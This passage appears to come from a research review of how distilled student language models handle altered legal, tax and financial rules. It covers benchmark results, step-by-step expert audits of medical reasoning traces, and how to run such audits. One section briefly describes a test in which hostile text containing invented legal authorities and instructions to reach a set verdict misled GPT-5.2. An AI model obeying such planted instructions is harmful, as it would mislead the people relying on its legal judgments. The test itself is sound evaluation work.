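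| Task and method | Original | New figures in the case | New figures in the statute | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of tax, direct | 58% | 53% | 56% | 50% |
| Amount of tax, with solver | 83% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Yes or no with arithmetic, direct | 93% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Yes or no with arithmetic, with solver | 94% | 95% | 94% | 92% |

When the models had to calculate the tax, new figures in the statute lowered their scores by only about 2 points on average. Most models that could do the calculation could also do it with a threshold that was new to them. Individual scores moved in both directions, with Claude Opus 4 falling from 49% to 30% and GPT-4o rising from 10% to 20%. Changing the case and the statute together lowered scores by about 9 points.

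The yes-or-no scores fell further, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation. They tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording from among reworded copies. After correcting for guesses and for a preference for certain positions in the list, they estimated that GPT-4o recognised 25–29% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 91%.

Memorisation doesn't explain the pattern of scores very well. Nine of the twelve models scored 95–99% on the original questions, then 83–86% on each of the sets with one kind of change. Among those the quiz covered, estimated memorisation ranged from about 47% to 92%, so if memorisation caused the drop, one would expect their scores to fall by different amounts. A shared group of difficult or faulty questions would explain the clustering better. The answers came from the Prolog version of the rules, so if the English version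 of a rule differed, a model that followed the English would lose the mark and the solver would not. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, so such a mismatch is possible but not established.

### When a solver applies the rules

The solver helped most when a model was bad at calculating. GPT-4o found the right amount of tax 10% of the time alone and 82% of the time with the solver. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 8% to 72%. The method is therefore attractive for a small student model, which could describe the case and leave the arithmetic to a program. But none of the twelve models tested was a small student, and describing a case in exact code also takes skill.

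The comparison also favours the solver because people had already written its rules. When a real threshold changes, somebody has to update the Prolog rules, and the model then doesn't need to understand the change. On questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, direct answers were better, averaging 89% against 79% with the solver.

A system with a solver can also decline to answer when the model's code fails a check. Kordjamshidi and colleagues quote earlier results from Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, in which R1 by itself gave the right amount of tax in 74% of cases and a wrong amount in the other 26%. With human-written rules and checks on its code, it gave the right amount in 19% of cases, a wrong amount in 2%, and no answer in the remaining 79%. A tax office might accept fewer answers in exchange for fewer errors if its mistakes were expensive enough,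 but it would still need staff to handle the unanswered cases.

### Changes that should and should not alter the outcome

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to legally relevant changes in Chinese criminal cases and ignore irrelevant ones. Some changes should alter the outcome, such as making an intentional act negligent or moving a stolen sum across a legal threshold. Others should not, such as rewording the facts, changing the defendant's gender or adding an irrelevant expert opinion.

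Testing a model only with irrelevant changes to a case, or only with relevant ones, is not enough. A model that gives every defendant the same verdict would pass the first test, and a model that changes its verdict at random would often pass the second.

The researchers compared GPT-5.2 with LexGuard, a system they built around it. In LexGuard, one copy of the model extracts facts and candidate statutes for the prosecution, and another does the same for the defence. A solver then checks whether the facts meet each statute's conditions. A language model translated the law into these conditions, which the researchers tested on known cases before use.

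| Score | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the answer after a relevant change | 74% | 84% |
| Choosing the correct statutes after a relevant change | 69% | 77% |
| Keeping the same statutes after a misleading addition | 6% | 26% |
| Choosing exactly the right statutes from a group of similar ones | 59% | 89% |

The first row counts any change of answer, so it would be misleading without the third. A model that always changed its answer would get full marks, and GPT-5.2 alone was nearly that unstable when given misleading text. This text was hostile and included invented legal authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. Ordinary irrelevant details may do less harm.

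Much of LexGuard's improvement came from the solver. On a combined measure of finding the right offences and leaving out the wrong ones, LexGuard scored 79%, GPT-5.2 alone 70%, and LexGuard without its solver 61%. Without the solver to check their work, the extra agents made the results worse. But the solver can't correct a wrong account of the facts, and about half of the misleading additions still succeeded against the full system. LexGuard also needed about ten model calls and 107 seconds per case, which would matter to a firm that runs a student model on one graphics card.

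Chen and colleagues note that their rules cover statutes but not case law or deliberately vague standards. A solver can compare a sum with a threshold, but it can apply a standard such as "reasonable care" only if someone has defined it as a set of conditions.

### Small models and other countries' law

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, compared seven small open models with two commercial ones on three unaltered tests. The best small model, Qwen3-A3B, averaged 46.5%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 47.2%. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Asking models to reason step by step raised their average score on contract clauses from 57% to 66%, but lowered their average score on identifying the legal rule a court decision stood for from 54% to 38%.

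Limits on answer length may explain some of this. Vaddi allowed 128 tokens for a direct answer, 256 for an answer with retrieved passages and 512 for step-by-step reasoning. The lowest-scoring model, Nemotron-9B, scored 11–14% with the shortest limit, 19–20% with the middle one and 25% with the longest, as would be expected if many of its answers were cut off before they reached a conclusion. DeepSeek's 7B student averaged more than 5,000 tokens on science questions, so a law firm that tested it this way would mostly measure the effect of the limit.

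Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, built a model that answers legal questions and runs on a phone. The 2-billion-parameter student learned from the answers and token probabilities of a 9-billion-parameter teacher, and it retrieves passages from Bangladeshi statutes before answering. On 50 questions, its answers overlapped with the reference answers about twice as much as those of the same base model with retrieval but no distillation. A practising lawyer rated the student's answers 4.16 out of 5 on average.

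The overlap score counts shared sequences of words, so it is a poor test of legal accuracy. "The tenant must leave within 30 days" and "the tenant must leave within 60 days" differ by only one word. The ratings are more useful, but they come from one lawyer, who rated answers based on unaltered law. Since the system reads its statutes from a file, a tester could change "30" to "60" in a passage and see whether the answer changed. The researchers didn't report such a test. They also dropped training answers with phrases such as "does not provide", which left the student model few examples of saying that the law didn't answer the question.

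Researchers can test a model on different law without inventing statutes by using another country's law. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge legal answers rather than write them. Each model saw a question, some legal text and two answers, and learned to prefer the answer that the text supported. The training data had 940 pairs of answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and 1,600 pairs on general subjects. The researchers then tested the models on US law.

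The 8-billion-parameter Ministral improved by 16.2 points on questions about state housing statutes, from 54.2% to 70.4%, and by 4.3 points on bar examination questions, from 56.4% to 60.7%. The bar examination gain amounts to five questions out of 117, so it could be chance. Before training, Ministral chose "yes" on almost every housing question, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. Afterwards it was right on 61% of the yes questions and 74% of the no questions. It had learned to tell the two apart to some extent, but much of the housing gain came from no longer choosing "yes" almost every time.

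Two Qwen3.5 models gained between 0 and 2.6 points on the same tests, which suggests that the transfer depends heavily on the model. Every model was given the relevant US text, so the tests measured careful reading more than knowledge of US law. R1's 8B student had the same training but wasn't included in the US tests. On a general test of judging, it gained 3.5 points while Ministral gained 15.9, so Ministral's results are a poor guide to how a student would perform.

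### Damaged tables and longer calculations

Financial questions are easy to alter because their answers come from formulas. Operating income, for example, is revenue minus the cost of goods sold and operating expenses. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from such formulas, and a program calculates the answers from invented company accounts. The program also records which table cells each answer uses, so the researchers can damage the other cells without changing the right answer.

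Two models, Gemma-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were tested on altered tables. Irrelevant values were deleted, digits were replaced with similar-looking letters, as a bad scanner might do, and rows from other companies were swapped in. The reported average falls in performance were 27.3 points for Gemma and 29.6 for DeepSeek on tables in the style of US quarterly reports, and 35.7 and 47.0 points respectively on simplified tables.

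On the report-style tables, changing the units or scale reduced accuracy by far the most, from 98.4% to 3% for Gemma and from 96.4% to 22% for DeepSeek. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the models ignored the unit labels. That would be a serious problem for a bank, because a model could read thousands as millions. But the scores would also be this low if the models gave the right amounts in units that the marking program didn't expect. Excluding that test and one that combined every kind of damage, accuracy fell by an average of about 17 points for Gemma and 21 for DeepSeek.

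The baseline may also be too high. Gemma scored 98.4% on a mixture of short and long questions, but 70% and 72% on separate sets of three-step and four-step questions. If the damaged tables had more long questions than the clean ones, question length caused part of the drop in accuracy.

Length certainly mattered on the simplified tables. Gemma scored 85% on six-step questions and 55% on eight-step ones, and DeepSeek went from 84% to 26%. If every step had the same independent chance of error, a score of 85% at six steps would imply

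$$0.85^{8/6} \approx 81\%$$

at eight. The real falls were much steeper, so the chance of error per step must have risen with length. Splitting a question into a series of smaller ones raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 55% to 87% on the simplified tables. A bank could do the same with a student, provided that somebody knows how to divide the problem.

### Right calculation, wrong decision

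A bank's liquidity ratio compares the cash it could raise quickly with the cash it might have to pay out in a crisis. With $50 million of eligible assets and $45 million of outflows, the ratio is 111%. If a credit downgrade makes $8 million of those assets ineligible, the ratio falls to 93%. A model can do the division correctly and still get the wrong ratio if it counts the ineligible assets.

*RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) contains 205 invented tasks of this type. In 30 of them, called long-horizon tasks, one event leads to another. For example, a fall in the market might reduce the value of a firm's collateral, force the firm to borrow, and push it over a limit on debt. Each model had one attempt at each task and passed only if every required part of the answer was right.

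| Model | Standard tasks | Long-horizon tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| R1's 32B student | 49.7% | 16.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 8.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4% | 0% |

This is the most direct evidence on distilled students in finance. Besides R1's student, the table includes Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which Microsoft trained on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and two finance models, Fin-o1 and DianJin-R1, also trained on larger models' reasoning. The latter three then had some reinforcement learning. The leading models did about as well on long-horizon tasks as on standard ones, but R1's student scored two thirds lower on the long-horizon tasks.

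The student passed 5 of the 30 long-horizon tasks, so its true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. The marking is also harsh on answers with many parts, because a task passes only if every part is correct. A model that gets each part right 95% of the time, independently, would pass a 25-part task only 28% of the time. DianJin-R1 failed one such task with 24 of 25 parts correct. It said the firm could pay out $2.4 million when the limit was $0.4 million, so the harsh mark seems fair in that case.

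Some of the mistakes followed correct calculations, so a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have missed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated that a borrower's chance of default would be 23.6% under stress. It then compared the borrower's unstressed figure, 13.4%, with the 15% warning level and reported no breach. Two GPT-6 models calculated that a bank's capital was falling but still accepted a claim that it had grown stronger.

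Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus made similar mistakes. It recommended selling assets to repair a bank's capital ratio, but the sales would have left the ratio at 5.61%, below the required 6%. In another task, it treated a $12 million repayment as an increase in debt and carried the error into the interest payments. Yousefi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. A bank can catch the first error with a few lines of ordinary code that check whether a proposed sale would leave the ratio below 6%.

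Training on finance didn't reliably help on these tasks. DianJin-R1, which was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, passed 14 of the 205 tasks, one more than that model. Research on reinforcement learning has also found that gains from training in law or finance transfer poorly to other tasks in such fields. This gives a bank a reason to test a distilled finance model on the bank's own tasks, but it isn't evidence that the model will fail them, because the research wasn't about distillation.

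### Checking the steps as well as the answer

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that automatically checks each step of a calculation. It has 290 question templates on 58 financial topics, and each template includes code that works out every intermediate result. The code can also fill in new figures, and the researchers used ten versions of each template.

A program marks each solution by pairing the model's steps with the reference steps in order. A pair scores well if the two steps have similar wording and their results are within 5% of each other. The steps count for 90% of the overall score and the final answer for 10%.

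The 5% margin allows for rounding, but it can hide a wrong method. Compound interest on $1,000 at 5% for three years is $157.63, and simple interest is $150. The difference is 4.8%, so a model that used simple interest when the question called for compound would still get credit for its final answer. A tester who raised the period to ten years would catch the mistake, because the figures would then be $628.89 and $500.

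Models with better reasoning steps didn't always give more correct final answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher overall score than Fin-o1 (54% against 42%) but gave the right final answer much less often (33% against 53%). A buyer who wants to rely on a student model's reasoning steps therefore needs both the overall score and the final-answer accuracy.

The finance students again trailed a general model. Fin-R1, trained on R1's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, got 53% of final answers right and DianJin-R1 got 38%, while the general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got 65%. But R1 itself scored only 29%, against 84% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is an implausible gap on questions that average about four steps at most. Xie and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and long reasoning may often have exceeded that limit or failed to follow the required format. The results are therefore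 stronger evidence that these models write long responses than that they are bad at finance.

### Did training in finance cost anything elsewhere?

A bank that trains a student model to answer financial questions better also needs to know whether the training has made it worse at other tasks. Yu and Gorlla (2026) tested for this in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* with Fin-SD, a self-distillation method. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B attempts a problem. If it fails, a frozen copy of the model is given the right answer, finds the first mistaken step and writes a short hint. Training then cuts off the attempt just before the mistake and teaches the model to continue for 100 tokens as the copy does when given the hint.

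Accuracy on 238 hard finance problems rose by 3.03 points to 72.19%, or about seven more problems solved. A fixed, generic hint did as well as a specific one, raising accuracy by 3.36 points. Yu and Gorlla suggest that finding where the reasoning goes wrong matters more than explaining the mistake.

Yu and Gorlla found that Fin-SD caused no material loss on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro or on 14 measures of compliance in financial settings. OpenThinker3-7B, by contrast, became much more willing to answer harmful requests after training on 1.2 million traces. Fin-SD changes the model far less because it trains only on short stretches of the model's own failed attempts, so its results don't show that heavier kinds of distillation avoid such losses. They also don't rule out losses on altered problems. When Kim and colleagues trained R1's 7B student on solutions it had written while it could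 see the answer, performance fell most on hard mathematics, a loss that Yu and Gorlla's two checks might miss.

### How far the results apply to students

Five of these nine studies included a distilled student. The only study that rewrote statutes had no distilled student, and the one that moved from Australian to US law left its distilled student out of the US tests.

| Study | Distilled models tested | What was new in the test |
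| --- | --- | --- |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | None | Figures in statutes and cases |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Relevant and irrelevant facts |
| Vaddi | None identified | Nothing |
| Kamal and colleagues | A 2B legal student | Nothing |
| Franzone and colleagues | R1's 8B student, but not on US law | Country |
| Larsen and colleagues | None identified | Damaged tables, longer calculations |
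| Yousefi and colleagues | R1's 32B student, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Fin-o1, DianJin-R1 | Invented cases, longer chains of events |
| Xie and colleagues | Fin-R1, Fin-o1, DianJin-R1 | Figures in templates |
| Yu and Gorlla | GPT-OSS-20B, distilled from itself | Nothing beyond new problems |

The large models' failures are more likely than their successes to carry over to students. If a misleading addition changes GPT-5.2's choice of statutes, there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller model trained to imitate written reasoning to do better. But a large model's ability to apply a rewritten tax threshold may depend on skill that a student lacks. In earlier results that Kordjamshidi and colleagues quote, R1 answered 92% of SARA's original yes-or-no questions correctly, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model the same size as R1's 32B student, answered 71% correctly.

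RiskReason adds a reason for caution about long cases, because the students trailed the leading models by far more on its long-horizon tasks than on its standard tasks. It has no matched pairs of old and new versions, so it can't show how a student would handle a changed rule. SARA+ has such pairs. It is also public and a program can grade the answers, so a law firm or tax office could run R1's students on it without paying an expert to write or grade questions.

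## Expert audits of the written reasoning, step by step

Most of the tests in medicine and law scored only the final answer. A doctor who reads a student model's reasoning before acting on its advice also needs the individual steps to be true. In a step audit, experts or another model judge whether each step taken from written traces contains a factual error. The step error rate is the share of judged steps that contain one.

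In a step audit, experts treat the trace as text that somebody will read. The audit doesn't test faithfulness, meaning whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied faithfulness by altering medical questions.

### The same student before and after distillation

The most thorough audit of a distilled student so far is *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, by Jiang, Peng and colleagues. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended thinking turned off, write two solutions to each of 10,178 MedQA training questions, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the resulting 20,356 traces. The student's own traces averaged only seven steps, so it differs from the R1 family, whose traces can run to thousands of tokens.

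For each of the 1,273 test questions, the researchers took one trace from the base model and one from the student and split both into steps. They used another language model, Kimi-K2.6, to label each step separately as correct, wrong or uncertain. They gave it the question, the options, the right answer and the step, but not the rest of the trace, and instructed it to ignore tone and confidence.

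Distillation improved the model on the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 9.6 percentage points to 3.4.

The student's reasoning steps were worse than the base model's. Excluding uncertain labels, Kimi flagged errors in 30.6% of the base model's steps and 50.3% of the student's. When every question counts equally, rather than every step, the average rise was 16.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7). The teacher's steps had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student wasn't simply repeating its teacher's mistakes.

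In one example, both models chose the right answer and discussed the same wrong option. The base model's step on that option was sound, but the student's step treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it.

The rise in errors is less dramatic as a count than as a percentage. The average trace went from 2.4 flagged steps to 3.2, while sound steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. A reader therefore sees less than one extra error per trace on average, but also far fewer sound steps.

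Two clinicians also labelled 450 steps, 150 each from the base model, the student and the teacher, without knowing which model wrote each step or what Kimi's verdict was. One found errors in 22.8% of the base model's steps, 35.8% of the student's and 4.4% of the teacher's. The other found 23.7%, 36.6% and 8.3%. Both found an error rate about 13 points higher in the student than in the base model, and they classed most of the errors as medically false or clinically critical.

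The clinicians' labels are good evidence that the steps got worse, but their agreement makes the size of the decline look more certain than it is, because both clinicians read the same steps. A simple random sample of 150 steps per model would leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way. The researchers also chose the steps partly by Kimi's labels, and the first clinician's raw counts were much closer, at 47 errors for the base model and 53 for the student. Weighting each group of steps by its share of the full set correctly adjusts for this sampling, but it makes the 13-point gap depend partly on Kimi's labels.

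Traces that reach the right answer still contain many wrong steps. On the 784 questions that both models answered correctly in the audited trace, the step error rate was 22.1% before distillation and 37.5% after. A developer who filtered this student's traces by their answers, as DeepSeek did with its teacher's, would still train the next student on many false medical claims.

### Why voting improved so much

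Voting gained 9.4 points, while a single answer gained 3.4. To see why, Jiang and colleagues ranked the options on each question by how often the base model chose them in 64 attempts. The right answer ranked first on 951 questions and second on 196.

When the right answer is second, it needs only a modest shift in votes to come first. If a wrong diagnosis has 34 votes and the right one has 24, moving 18 votes to the right one gives it 42, a clear majority. The average shift was about 18 votes on questions where the right answer had been second. Distillation turned 159 wrong votes into right ones, 123 of them on these questions, and turned 40 right votes into wrong ones.

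The medical student model mostly chose better among answers that its base model already gave. On the 48 questions that the base model had never answered correctly, the student's vote was right on seven. In mathematics, by contrast, R1's 7B student solved problems that its base model missed no matter how many attempts it had.

The reasoning steps got worse in every group, including by 19 points on the runner-up questions that supplied most of the gain. The voted answers could still improve because the vote counts only the letter each sample ends on, not the claims leading to it.

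The 84.1% accuracy comes from a vote over 64 attempts. A clinic that asks once should expect the average accuracy of a single attempt, which rose from 71.4% to 76.2%. The vote produces only an answer, so if a doctor wants to see the reasoning, the software has to show one of the 64 traces. The audit suggests that about half of the steps in that trace would contain something Kimi would label false.

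### Could the measurement be wrong?

Some of the damage comes from just 4.3% of the training data. When the teacher kept failing a question, the researchers showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that. Retraining without these hinted traces reduced the rise on 500 questions from 16.0 points to 11.8. Kim and colleagues had found similar harm when R1's 7B student trained on solutions it had written while shown the answer. Developers can avoid this part of the problem by dropping questions that the teacher can't solve.

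The measured error rate depends heavily on the judge. GLM-4-32B flagged 9.7% of the base model's steps and 17.3% of the student's, while Hunyuan-A13B flagged 18.2% and 26.0%. Neither result is strong evidence, because both judges labelled more than half of all steps uncertain. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the rise is 1.6 points for GLM, 0.25 for Hunyuan and 18.1 for Kimi. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes mainly from Kimi and the clinicians.

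Seeing the right answer might also have biased Kimi's ratings against steps that explored other diagnoses. Its ratings without the answer still showed a rise of 14.2 points, but the increase in errors among steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, one of the more striking findings, was much smaller. With the answer visible, the error rate for these steps had doubled from 31.1% to 61.8%. Without it, the rates were 33.2% and 43.3%, and the question-by-question difference could be due to chance.

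Style and layout don't explain the result. When the researchers rewrote the base model's steps as smooth prose and the student's as numbered outlines, the rise was still 18.6 points. When they cut all traces into pieces of equal length, it was 15.2 points. The second check matters because a single false claim makes a whole step count as wrong, so a model that puts more claims in each step would have more steps marked wrong even if its claims were equally reliable.

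### Where the pattern holds and where it stops

The table gives accuracy on a single answer and the pooled step error rate, each before and after distillation. Kimi was the judge throughout. The first seven rows are for students trained on medical data, and the last two are for students trained separately on arithmetic or science.

| Student and test | Accuracy | Step error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
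| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 72.9% → 76.3% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K arithmetic | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
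| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The MedMCQA row is the most relevant to extrapolation. Its questions also come from medical examinations, but from a different source than the training data. Accuracy no longer improved on them, but step errors still rose. A hospital whose cases differ from the training questions could therefore get worse reasoning with no gain in accuracy. On MedBullets5, a set of harder clinical cases, accuracy and step errors both rose. The step error rates on MedBullets5 are higher partly because the researchers split the traces differently.

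Larger students also got worse, but by less. With every question weighted equally, the rise was 3.9 points for the 14B student and 5.2 points for the 32B student. A hospital would probably choose a model closer to these sizes, so the 16-point figure may overstate the hospital's risk.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how tightly an answer constrains the reasoning behind it. Checking the answer to a four-option question can confirm that the diagnosis is a clot in the lung, but not what the trace says about five other diseases. A capable student model learns the form of an expert's explanation, including its mechanisms and exclusions, but lacks some of the knowledge to fill it in correctly. On this account, the harm requires a loosely constrained explanation, a clean teacher, and a student good enough to imitate the form.

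Each exception lacks one of these. ARC-Challenge has short explanations tied closely to the answer, and the base model had little room to improve on it. Mistral-7B started from such a low baseline that the traces taught it medical knowledge it lacked. On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the teacher's steps were worse than the base model's.

The account is plausible, but the researchers explained each exception differently, and only after seeing the results. GSM8K is also barely an exception, since step errors rose there too. A better test would be to predict the result in a new field before anyone runs the audit. The account implies that student models trained on bar examination questions should get worse, because checking the answer letter can't verify a discussion of case law. Those trained on multi-step financial calculations should decline less, because a wrong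 intermediate figure usually makes the total wrong.

No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. The researchers trained each student only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. All the medical tests are examination questions, and nobody has run this audit on ward notes or on R1's students. Long R1 traces would need a different marking rule, because they often contain a wrong step that the model later corrects, and a judge given one step at a time would count that step as an error.

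### What a reader would notice

Although the traces became less reliable after distillation, their use of words such as "may" and "likely" barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the researchers' measure. These words still helped to identify errors within a trace, since a step that contained one was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than a step without. But error rates rose for both kinds of step. If half the steps in each model's traces contain such a word, the steps without one would be wrong about 18% of the time before distillation and 39% after.

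The student could still hedge. The researchers found a pattern that controlled hedging words in the base model's late-layer activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Removing the pattern cut the combined probability of these words from 50.4% to 0.2% at places where hedging was likely. Further tests suggested that the late layers still controlled hedging after distillation. In a smaller experiment, freezing those layers during training made no clear difference to step errors.

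A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the end of each step, predicted which steps Kimi would flag somewhat better than the wording did. Given a random flagged step and a random sound one, it scored the flagged step higher about 82% of the time, for both the base model and the student. Part of that comes from position, because a probe can easily detect how far along a step is, and the error rate in the base model's traces rose from 8.9% in the first fifth to 46.0% in the last. The result doesn't show that the model internally represents which of its steps are false.

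The researchers also tested whether the extra errors arise because the student picks an answer first and then justifies it. Before writing any reasoning, the base model assigned a probability of 0.75 to its eventual answer, compared with 0.64 for the student, and the student also settled on its answer later. These results are the opposite of what that explanation predicts, and the cause of the extra errors remains unknown.

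### Comparable audits in law and finance

The closest comparison gives a more hopeful result. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B students on respiratory diagnosis and insider-trading cases, with a much larger Qwen model as teacher. It counted a trace as valid only if every step agreed with the evidence and with domain rules. Plain imitation of the teacher raised the share of valid traces from 20.5% to 49.4% in medicine and from 35.3% to 45.7% in law.

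Two differences from the MedQA experiment may explain this result. The base model was weak at both tasks, getting 36% of diagnoses and 45% of legal conclusions right, so it resembles Mistral-7B more than Qwen3-8B, which already scored 73% on MedQA. The teacher's traces were also cleaner, because a checking system compared every step with written domain rules and sent faulty traces back for revision. When the researchers removed revision from their full method, the share of valid traces fell by an average of 29 percentage points across medicine, law and a third task, finding faults in industrial equipment.

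Even so, validity rose less than accuracy. After plain imitation, an average of 19.1% of right answers across the three tasks came from a trace with at least one confirmed error. Zhang and colleagues propose finding the first wrong step in the student's own attempt, keeping everything before it, and training the student to continue correctly from there. This method cut the figure to 4.4%. It is the best candidate remedy so far, but it needs somebody to write down the rules of the field, and a checker built on those rules can't catch errors the rules don't cover.

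*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) also found improvement from a weak start. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical traces raised the share of steps consistent with medical textbooks from 49.7% to 63.4%, though each step did less to narrow down the answer. The 7B model distilled from R1 reached only 56.5% after the same training, and its average accuracy was 38%, against 53% for the trained Qwen model. Its earlier distillation on mathematics and code therefore gave it no advantage in learning medicine.

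Legal audits need to look for omissions as well as errors. If a claimant must prove that an accident was sudden, unforeseen and external, a reasoning trace that discusses only the first two can be correct in every line and still not show that the claim succeeds. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned about 24,000 Korean court judgments into lists of the issues the courts had decided. They scored each trace on how many issues it covered and how many it got right. Reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter model more accurate on the issues it discussed, but it discussed fewer of them. None of the models tested was identified as a distilled reasoning student, but the same could happen with any small model.

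In finance, the mismatch can be reversed, as in a case from *RusFinChain* (2026) where nearly all of a model's steps were right but its final sum was wrong. A program can catch that error, whereas catching a false medical exclusion takes an expert. Xie and colleagues separate wrong formulas from arithmetic errors in financial traces, which is useful because a calculator fixes only the arithmetic.

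### How far to trust a model as judge

Expert time is expensive, so most step audits rely on a language model for the bulk of the marking. The usual check is to compare its labels with an expert's. Raw agreement flatters both, because two people who mostly say "correct" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two judges give the same label to a share $A$ of the steps, and luck alone would make them match on a share $C$, then

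$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}.$$

The two clinicians in the MedQA audit agreed on 81.6% of labels. Chance alone would have given about 58.6%, so kappa was 0.56, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

That level of agreement is ordinary for this kind of work. Physicians who labelled 5,763 steps for *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.69, and two independent clinicians in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reached 0.47. Lawyers can do better with a precise list of questions. Two groups working from the issue lists of Lee and colleagues scored 0.87 on a related measure. The best language models scored 0.74 on that measure, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.20.

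Model judges also err in different directions. Kimi was harsher than the clinicians, while the judges that Lee and colleagues tested were more lenient than lawyers. All four judges in the missing-information study were more lenient than its stricter clinician, and combining their votes didn't help. However, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models matched the original experts more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases.

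An LLM judge can fail on unfamiliar material, just as the student model can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with experts on ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but poorly on altered ones (0.24). Some kinds of error are also harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues inserted errors into medical traces and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find them. It outperformed all 20 general and medical models they prompted for the same task, but still missed nearly half of the cases where a necessary earlier step was absent and about a third of the missing safety checks.

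### Running a small audit

A hospital or law firm needs a step audit if staff will read the traces or if someone will train another model on them. The audit should use the organisation's own cases, with enough unfamiliar ones to score separately, and it should include traces that reached the right answer.

It is better to take a few steps from many traces than every step from a few, because errors in one trace tend to come together. If $m$ steps come from each trace and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then $n$ steps carry about as much information as

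$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 and a true error rate of 36%, three steps from each of 100 traces would give a margin of about 6 points either way. The same 300 steps taken from 34 whole traces would give nearly 9. At two minutes a step, either sample would take each expert ten hours. Auditing the base model or a rival on the same cases doubles the work, but it shows whether distillation or the choice of product made the steps worse.

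The experts shouldn't know which model wrote a step or what an automatic judge decided. All the steps should have the same layout, since numbered lists and flowing prose can reveal which model wrote them. For a sample of whole traces, the experts should also list, before reading the model's version, the issues that a good answer must cover. *LexReward* (2026) provides a ready set of questions for legal traces: whether the steps come in a logical order, whether any essential step is missing, and whether the source supports each inference.

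Two experts should label every step independently, and a third can settle disagreements. Low agreement on the first 30 or so steps usually means that the instructions are vague, for example about whether to mark a step wrong when it rules out a disease because a common symptom is absent. Rewriting the instructions at that point takes less work than labelling the other 270 steps twice.

A model judge can extend the audit to thousands of steps once the experts' labels show how it errs. If it flags a share $f$ of all steps, catches a share $h$ of the real errors and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the sound steps, the estimated true error rate is

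$$\frac{f-a}{h-a}.$$

If a judge flags half of all steps, catches 90% of errors ($h$) and wrongly flags 25% of sound steps ($a$), the true error rate is about 38%. The organisation has to measure $h$ and $a$ separately for each model it compares, because a judge may be harsher on one model's style. *AI Consilium* (2026) also recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, since good agreement on facts doesn't imply good agreement on safety.

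The audit report should give each expert's error rate and the rate after disagreements are settled, along with the margin of error, kappa and the number of uncertain steps. It should give separate results for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and for traces with right and wrong answers. It should also grade errors by the harm they could do, because otherwise a wrong date for a drug's approval counts the same as a wrong dose.

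## What interpretability methods can and cannot show

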